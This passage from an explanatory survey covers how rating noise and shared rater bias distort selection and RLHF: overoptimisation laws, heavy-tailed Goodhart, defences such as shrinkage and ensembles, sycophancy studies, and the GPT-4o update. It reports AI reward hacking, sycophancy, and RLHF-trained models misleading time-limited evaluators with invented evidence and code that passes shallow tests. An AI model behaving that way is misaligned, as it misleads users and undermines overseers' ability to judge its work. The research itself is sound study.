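Suppose there are 16 candidates, so $\kappa_n$ is 1.77, and quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is about 2.5 but its true quality is about 1.25, so half of its score is rating error. If four people rate each candidate, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the reliability rises to 0.8. The winner's score then falls to about 1.98, while its true quality rises to about 1.58. With perfect ratings, the winner's true quality would be 1.77.

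The formula also shows that the damage is limited in this simple case. With 100 candidates rated once each, the winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. The gap between score and quality is 1.77, up from 1.25 with 16 candidates, but this winner is still better than the earlier one. When errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting harder wastes effort and creates false expectations, but it does not lower quality. Quality falls only under some other condition, such as when most candidates are worse than what they would replace.

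### Keeping whatever scores better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a system of that kind. A language model works from a written instruction and writes four new versions of it each round. The system scores them on a small set of test questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The noise comes from the small number of questions rather than from human raters, but the selection step is the same. Hu and Tang could also measure each version's quality much more accurately by scoring it on 600 held-out questions.

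The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and the model, and the average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Under these conditions, a positive score is weak evidence that a rewrite helped. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by $e$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$. The rewrite will still get a positive score 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement error averages $1.53e$, so the system records an average gain of $0.53e$ even though accuracy fell by $e$.

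In a pre-registered study with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the final instruction's score on 16 reused questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the larger set also produced better instructions, and the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference. False reports of progress were much more common than real declines in accuracy. On a third task, sorting bank customers' queries, the system reported a gain of 12.5 points with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

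Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another picked the winner on half of the questions and kept it only if it won again on the other half. A third, Bayesian rule estimated each rewrite's true effect from the scores and an earlier pilot run, and kept the best one if its estimate was positive. None of them beat the simple rule over whole runs. With 16 questions, the significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain on TREC for the two models. The split test and the Bayesian rule ended 1.6 and 2.1 points behind on average, differences that may be due to chance.

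Reusing the same questions may explain these results. The current version won partly because it happened to do well on those questions, and a challenger has to beat that lucky score. This makes the simple rule stricter than it looks, and tightening it further would block real improvements. Hu and Tang found that the measured gains of later winners were inflated less than a model that assumes fresh questions predicts. This fits the explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

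### Overoptimising a reward model

A reward model is reused much more heavily, because its errors are fixed and a training run may use millions of its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves towards answers that such a model scores highly. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked its gold score.

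They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula:

$$d = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 0.19 for two answers, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and two curves fitted the gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \alpha\sqrt d - \beta d, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\log\sqrt d\,\big)$$

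The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. On the first curve, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$, when $\sqrt d = \alpha/2\beta$, and falls back to zero at four times that KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given value of $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

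The training labels behind these curves contained no random errors, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner. The curves therefore do not measure human noise. The gold score declined because the small models made mistakes in generalising from a limited number of pairs, and perfectly consistent raters would not have prevented this. Gao and colleagues also prove that independent normal errors can make the gold score lag behind the proxy but cannot make it fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

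Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, has warned about training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people. This is the third view applied to much more capable optimisers. The 2022 curves are not evidence for or against the warning, because they describe models too weak to manipulate the proxy.

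The 2022 experiments also left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a formula for this. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $d$ satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about any others. At best, then, a policy can find the best suitable answer among those $2M$, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm. To test the formula, the paper used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although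 for the smallest reward models a curve in $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

Under the new result, the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. The KL budget should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In the theory, exceeding this budget brings no further gain, but it need not bring a loss. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy leads to a plateau. Real reward models are not ideal in this sense, so optimising them can also lead to a decline.

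### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

Before optimising a proxy, a developer would like to know how much doing so can improve outcomes, as measured by human ratings instead of another model's scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a method for this called PACE. It starts from a pool of candidates, each with a proxy score $r_i$ and at least two human ratings. Gentle optimisation gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^{t r_i}$, which is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $t = 1/\beta$. As $t$ increases, candidates with high proxy scores count for more, and the average human rating changes.

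Let $J$ be a candidate's average human rating minus the average for the pool, and let $Z$ be its proxy score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write $s$ for $t$ times the standard deviation of the proxy scores. For small $s$, the gain in human rating and the KL divergence $d$ are approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx \mathbb{E}[JZ]\,s + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[JZ^2]\,s^2, \qquad d \approx \tfrac12 s^2 + \tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]\,s^3$$

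Solving the second equation for $s$ and putting the result into the first gives the forecast:

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt d + B\,d$$

$$A = \sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}[JZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

$A$ measures how closely human ratings follow the proxy across the whole pool. $B$ depends on the extremes and tends to be negative when candidates with very high proxy scores are worse than the overall trend suggests. The second part of the formula corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, $A$ is 0.71. At $d = 0.10$, the first term alone predicts a gain of 0.22, and a $B$ of −0.3 reduces it to 0.19.

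Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items in each dataset, checked the forecast on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In most tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters as the target, so these tests directly measure the effect of optimising against a single noisy rater. In the last row of the table, GPT-4o's scores replaced that rater's. All figures are for $d = 0.10$, in the units of each dataset's ratings.

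| What people rated | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A only | Error from reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |

The full forecast missed by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. The forecast in the last column uses only how much the ratings and the proxy scores vary. It assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality, and it did badly on everything except stories. High agreement between raters is therefore a poor guide to how much an optimiser can gain from their scores.

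More flexible methods, such as fitting a rising curve of human ratings against proxy scores, predicted the gain about as well as PACE. PACE is also sensitive to outliers. When Choi and colleagues changed 1% of the proxy scores in the story data to extreme values, the new estimates of $B$ were unrelated to the original ones. They also trained a small model with DPO, using a second reward model as the target. The gain was about half of what reweighting the same answers to the same KL divergence would have given.

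The forecast has the same form as the 2022 curve for best-of-n, with $A$ in place of α and $B$ in place of −β. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because any smooth gain along this path starts out as a multiple of $\sqrt d$ plus a multiple of $d$. The 2022 constants came from experiments with KL divergences of up to about 10, whereas Choi and colleagues estimate theirs before any optimisation and mostly check them only up to 0.10. Even best-of-2, with a KL divergence of 0.19, is usually outside that range. With an $A$ of 0.71 and a $B$ of −0.3, the formula would peak at a KL divergence of about 1.4, which is 14 times the tested limit. Choi and colleagues treat a negative $B$ only as a sign that gains are levelling off, and do not use it to predict a peak.

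### Errors with heavy tails

Developers mainly rely on the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. In the 2022 experiments it worked like early stopping. The policy stopped improving sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. The penalty can protect quality only if reaching extreme scores requires a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can reach them with almost no divergence when the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

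Suppose that the starting policy produces answers with a reward error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy raises this probability to $1/t$ and otherwise stays the same. Its average reward goes up by at least about 1, since it collects errors of at least $t$ a fraction $1/t$ of the time. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac1t\,\log\frac{1/t}{t^{-3}} = \frac{2\log t}{t}$$

This divergence is 0.014 for $t$ = 1,000 and 0.00003 for $t$ = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore obtain the same reward for an arbitrarily small penalty by making its rare bad answers rarer and more extreme. If large errors instead have probability $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1 however large $t$ is. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's average reward can be arbitrarily high while its average quality is no better than at the start, because nearly all of its answers are unchanged.

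Kwa and colleagues also prove a result for lighter tails. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. They tested two open reward models. One model's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model but were harder to classify on random strings. The other's scores looked light-tailed on random strings, the only text they tried it on. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but the best they found were so improbable that using them for 1% of answers would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their theorem about heavy-tailed errors therefore describes a possible failure of future reward models more than an observed one, and putting an upper limit on the reward rules that failure out. The assumption that errors are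 independent of quality is harder to defend, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examine the same question for best-of-n. Rank all the possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at quantile $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The winner's average quality is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

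The factor $n u^{n-1}$ puts more and more weight on the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. A reward model may thus rank most answers well and still fail, if quality falls among the answers that it scores highest. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can decline only if $Q$ turns downward somewhere. What happens at the top depends on the errors:

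| Errors in the proxy score | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises, then levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but larger for bad answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

The first three rows assume that errors are independent of quality and that quality has an upper limit. The last row shows that a decline does not require heavy tails. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a quality of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, and the other half are bad, with a quality of 0 and an error standard deviation of 2. Good answers make up 62% of those scoring above 1, 50% of those above 2, and only 6% of those above 4. Moderate selection favours good answers, but the very highest scores nearly always belong to bad answers with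 large errors.

Such failures were uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by proxy score were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One reward model did best with only two answers to choose from and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse than a random choice from the start, losing 7.6 to 17.1 points. In the other 59 combinations, the top-scoring answers were better than average, but a test with 32 answers can't show what would happen with thousands.

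### Fresh ratings, shrinkage and early stopping

The simplest defence is to rate the winner again and ignore the scores that selected it. In the example with 16 candidates, a fresh rating averages 1.25, which is the winner's actual worth. Hu and Tang tried this by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, for a tenth of the cost of the search. That error is still about as large as a typical gain. Fresh ratings also come after selection, so they can't change which candidate won, although a developer can use them to decide against releasing it.

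Fresh ratings can help more if they are collected during training. A developer can collect ratings of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and continue training from there. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, each covering an equal part of $\sqrt d$, would add $\beta\sqrt d\,\log k$ to the final gold score. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round.

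Shrinkage corrects the scores before a candidate is chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a parallel article a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The simplest form multiplies each score's distance from the average by the score's reliability. If all scores are equally reliable, the candidates stay in the same order and only the forecast improves. The order can change if some candidates have more ratings than others. For example, if quality and each rater's error both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 2.0 above average from one rater shrinks to 1.0, while a mean score of 1.5 above average from four raters shrinks to 1.2, so the second candidate is the better choice.

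Shrinkage is only as good as its assumptions about how much candidates really differ. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which deals with online experiments, gives every experiment its own shrinkage factor. An estimate $\hat\theta_i$ with standard error $\hat\sigma_i$ moves towards the general average $m_0$:

$$m_0 + \frac{\lambda_i\tau}{\lambda_i\tau + \hat\sigma_i^2}\,\big(\hat\theta_i - m_0\big)$$

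Here τ is the typical variance of true effects and $\lambda_i$ adjusts it for experiment $i$. An unusually large effect can have a large $\lambda_i$, so the method shrinks it less than a uniform rule would. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinking each reported gain by an estimated reliability removed most of the average overstatement, but the results for particular tasks and models were still wrong by up to 8.5 points.

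Early stopping limits how far the scores are optimised without changing the scores themselves. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the reward models whose top scores were unreliable and to set a maximum number of answers, $n$, to choose from for each, then tested the limits on the other half. Compared with always choosing from 32 answers, the limits raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points over all 65. Choosing less greedily among the top scorers worked about as well as setting a limit. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good at identifying the reward models that needed one. Either way, the developer needs some answers whose true quality is known.

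### Ensembles, pessimism and uncertainty discounts

Reward models trained on the same ratings from different random starting weights tend to agree on familiar kinds of answer and disagree on strange ones. A developer can optimise their average score, their minimum, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A bad answer then gets a high score only if most of the models overrate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

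Averaging models, like averaging raters, cannot remove the errors they all share. Models that learn from the same labels share the mistakes in those labels. Where they all make the same mistake, they agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

Pessimism extends the idea of penalising unfamiliar answers to a single reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network, using only problems from GSM8K, to predict the internal features the reward model computes for typical answers. The prediction is poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward before choosing the best of $n$. In their tests, a three-billion-parameter language model generated up to 512 answers to each question. The table gives the share of correct answers at $n$ = 512.

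| Choice of answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Choosing by reward alone had reached 79.3% on GSM8K at a smaller $n$ before it declined, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward model altogether would have worked better. Most of the benefit apparently came from choosing typical answers, which are often right on questions like these. On a task that calls for originality, the same penalty might reject the best candidate.

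Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement as a warning and gives a reward less weight when an ensemble's estimates differ or when annotators rate the same action differently. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with other methods in simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The annotators were also simulated. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which is plausible for random errors. But if most annotators prefer the answer that flatters them, their ratings agree, so the method barely discounts the reward for flattery and the optimiser can still pursue it.

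## The view that the errors lean in one direction

If most raters like flattery, a discount for disagreement fails, and so do most other quality checks, because they look for inconsistency and these ratings are consistent. On the fourth view, shared bias is therefore more dangerous than random error, which shows up in the data as inconsistency.

### What agreement hides

Suppose each score is the sum of quality and flattery, $y = q + f$, which are independent and equally variable. All raters give the same score, so agreement is perfect and reliability is 1. But as with random error of the same size, a candidate with score $y$ has an expected quality of only $y/2$, so on average half of the score gained by selection is flattery. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 16 candidates again scores 2.50 on average and has an average quality of 1.25. Extra raters and fresh ratings help against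 random error, but with flattery, using a thousand raters still leaves the winner's average quality at 1.25, and rating the winner again still gives an average of 2.50.

Flattery and quality may also pull against each other, for instance when the user is wrong. If $V_q$ and $V_f$ are the variances of quality and flattery, and $C$ is their covariance, the winner's average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_n\,\frac{V_q + C}{\sqrt{V_q + V_f + 2C}}$$

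where $\kappa_n$ is again the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. This is negative whenever $C$ is below $-V_q$. Suppose flattery has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.6 with it. The best-rated of 16 candidates is then 0.22 worse than one picked at random, and choosing from more candidates makes it worse still. Independent normal errors can't do this.

Ratings contain no information about $V_f$ or $C$, so the evidence for this view comes from studies that measured quality in some other way, or that altered one feature of an answer and recorded how the ratings changed.

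### Agreement and praise

The most studied of these biases is raters' liking for agreement and praise. Researchers call the corresponding behaviour in language models sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants, which gave warmer feedback on a poem if the user claimed to have written it and often dropped correct answers when the user questioned them. To see whether human ratings encouraged this, they had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

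Optimisation can amplify a lean of that size. If agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 55%, its Bradley-Terry score rises by 0.20. If β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by $e^{2.0}$, or about seven. But when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

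Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects the people who rate it. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The reply or chatbot either endorsed the participant's behaviour or did not. Participants rated the endorsing versions 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who received them were also 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so the live-chat results show that flattery changed people's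 minds, but not that it changed them for the worse.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers evidence for this. In that study, 200 people each used one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy questions such as a four-day week. On a separate test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly above the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic. With about 50 people per version, the study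 could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that raters penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. If so, an optimiser would soon stop gaining from adding more flattery.

Agreement is also often right. When a user's claim is true, the answer should confirm it, and raters who prefer that answer are choosing the better one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three public datasets. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. It matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

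| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chose the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

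These figures are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people prefer flattery and models learn it from them. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader judged invalid, which fits the experiments on personal conflicts. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no lean. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their raters, so nobody can say which difference matters.

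Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model could become biased towards agreement even if the raters are not. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will usually be right to prefer responses that agree, and the model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

### The GPT-4o update

The public encountered a bias of this kind after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon complained that it had become fawning. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists the changes in the update, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage of OpenAI's account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

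According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter's account of the episode, the offline evaluations before the launch missed the problem, and the human testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users, who responded favourably, and then launched it.

That last test was very unlikely to have a different result, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same measure it had just added to training. The trial showed that the optimisation had worked, but if people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a test that counts them.

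OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. The episode is the clearest case of shared bias damaging a widely used product, but it was not a controlled experiment, because the update combined several changes. The thumbs signal might have done little harm if the main reward signal had kept its old weight. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment.

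### Length, format and confidence

A model can always write more, which makes length an easy bias to exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers in the three settings they studied. They then trained policies on a reward that measured only length, which reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF.

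Confident wording has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and found that the tone distorted how many factual errors people perceived. This is worse than a preference for bold type or bullet points, which need not stop raters from reporting errors accurately when asked. Assertive wording distorts those reports, so asking specifically about accuracy does not remove the bias.

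The usual remedy for length is statistical. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ranking. In the simplest version,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,\ell_{AB}\big)$$

where $\ell_{AB}$ is how much longer A is than B, relative to their total length, and γ measures how much length helps. If $\gamma\,\ell_{AB}$ is 0.4, the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of the time, and the model attributes that advantage to length and leaves the scores alone. Length turned out to matter far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction some small models fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

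The correction removes everything that correlates with length, including real quality. If thorough answers are both longer and better, a model that gives them loses points it deserved. The regression cannot distinguish padding from substance, so γ measures bias only to the extent that length has no value in itself.

### Answers that persuade

Raters may share a limitation unrelated to taste, such as too little time. If they all have five minutes to check an answer, they will all miss mistakes that take ten minutes to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF, a standard training process, affects outputs that people have limited time to check. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, tasks with known right answers, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each output. After RLHF, people approved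 of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but after training some backed wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator would think to run. The same raters therefore made more mistakes as training went on. A study of rating quality on the original model's outputs would have underestimated the shared bias that training later exposed. This connects the fourth view to the third, because shared bias is most harmful among unusual answers that only optimisation reaches.

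### What raters believe about the system

Suppose two clips show a self-driving car reaching its destination. In one it takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never makes mistakes and much worse for one that sometimes does, so a rater's choice depends on how capable they think the car is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the preference model. In simplified form,

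$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[v_A - v_B]\big)$$

where $v$ is how good the actions in each clip are if the system carries on afterwards in the way the rater imagines, and α sets how consistent the rater is.

If raters are too optimistic, they teach the car to take the cliff road. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a simple case with noiseless choices. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is now the discount on later rewards. At γ = 0.95, the loss can be up to 20 times the misjudgement. In simulations, raters were often wrong to assume that the system would act perfectly.

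In a human study, telling people different things about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Annotators on one project usually read the same instructions, so an inflated description of the agent would bias their ratings in the same direction. A developer can easily reduce this bias by describing the system's abilities accurately.

### Raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that tiredness and distress shift raters' judgement in a particular direction. This would create a shared bias, whereas mere carelessness would add random error. They suspect that people who spend their days reading about abuse and suicide come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

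Let a fraction $\phi$ of the labels come from raters in such a state, and let the state raise the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$. The recorded preference then shifts by $\phi\delta$. If $\phi$ is a fifth and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the shift is three percentage points, however many labels there are. This happens even if raters don't influence one another, as long as the state is common and pushes their choices in the same direction.

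Correlation between raters limits what averaging can achieve and also makes the lean in their errors harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each group under shared conditions, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all their ratings is only about as precise as the average from 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on preference raters, and the evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes mainly from content moderators, so drift in raters' state is for now a plausible bias of unknown size. They offer a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for testing it. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to disturbing material, and only companies with rater-level records can check it. Outsiders could test whether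 models are unusually comforting on distressing topics and normal on neutral ones, but a company might have trained for that pattern on purpose.

### Raters who use AI

Some ratings may come from an AI instead of the human rater. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Their tasks across various projects include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, partly to keep it from being sycophantic.

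The central claim is well supported. Cox spoke to three contractors and saw internal documents that forbid AI use. One contractor admitted using AI and showed what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, confirmed that it removes people it catches. It is unknown how common the practice is, because one contractor spoke of "tons" of people caught among thousands but nobody gave a rate. It is also unclear whether contractors used AI to choose the ratings or only to write the accompanying comments. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and work finished too fast. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks a button, the only one of these signs left is speed.

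If many raters do this with the same few chatbots, their errors will be the chatbots' errors, and agreement between raters will go up. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices dilute the signal, and picking the worst answer reverses it, but a rater who deliberately picks the worst answer tends to disagree with everyone else, which the methods for weighting individual raters can detect. Those methods would give a high weight to the contractors who share a chatbot, because they agree with each other.

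### Blinding, auditing and better raters

Some biases depend on how a candidate is presented, and randomising the presentation turns them into noise. Suppose A should win 55% of comparisons with B, but raters give whichever candidate comes first an extra five percentage points. If A always comes first, it wins 60%. If the order is random, A wins 60% of the half where it comes first and 50% of the other half, which averages to the correct 55%.

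In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The replies were identical, but participants who believed a person had written them rated their quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. Hiding the source removes that difference, but not the effect of flattery, which is in the text and swayed participants just as much under either label. Cold, machine-like flattery also swayed people's judgement about as much as warm flattery. Controlling for style is therefore unlikely to remove a bias towards agreement.

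Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers sort comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, look for a preference for agreement with invalid claims, and give less weight to the comparisons that show it. They have not yet tested whether a model trained on the reweighted data is less sycophantic. The method also needs a grader that can tell valid claims from invalid ones, and for moral claims, making that distinction is a large part of the original problem.

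Experts and people with better tools should miss fewer errors. The advertisement reviewers, for example, became less consistent but more accurate with their new tools. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they were shown model-written criticisms of it. The developer has to make sure that the criticisms are right, or the raters will share the critic's mistakes. Experts also need to know what to look for. The GPT-4o testers noticed that something was wrong, but they had no instruction to look for sycophancy, and favourable numbers from users outweighed their vague unease.

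### Ratings against later outcomes

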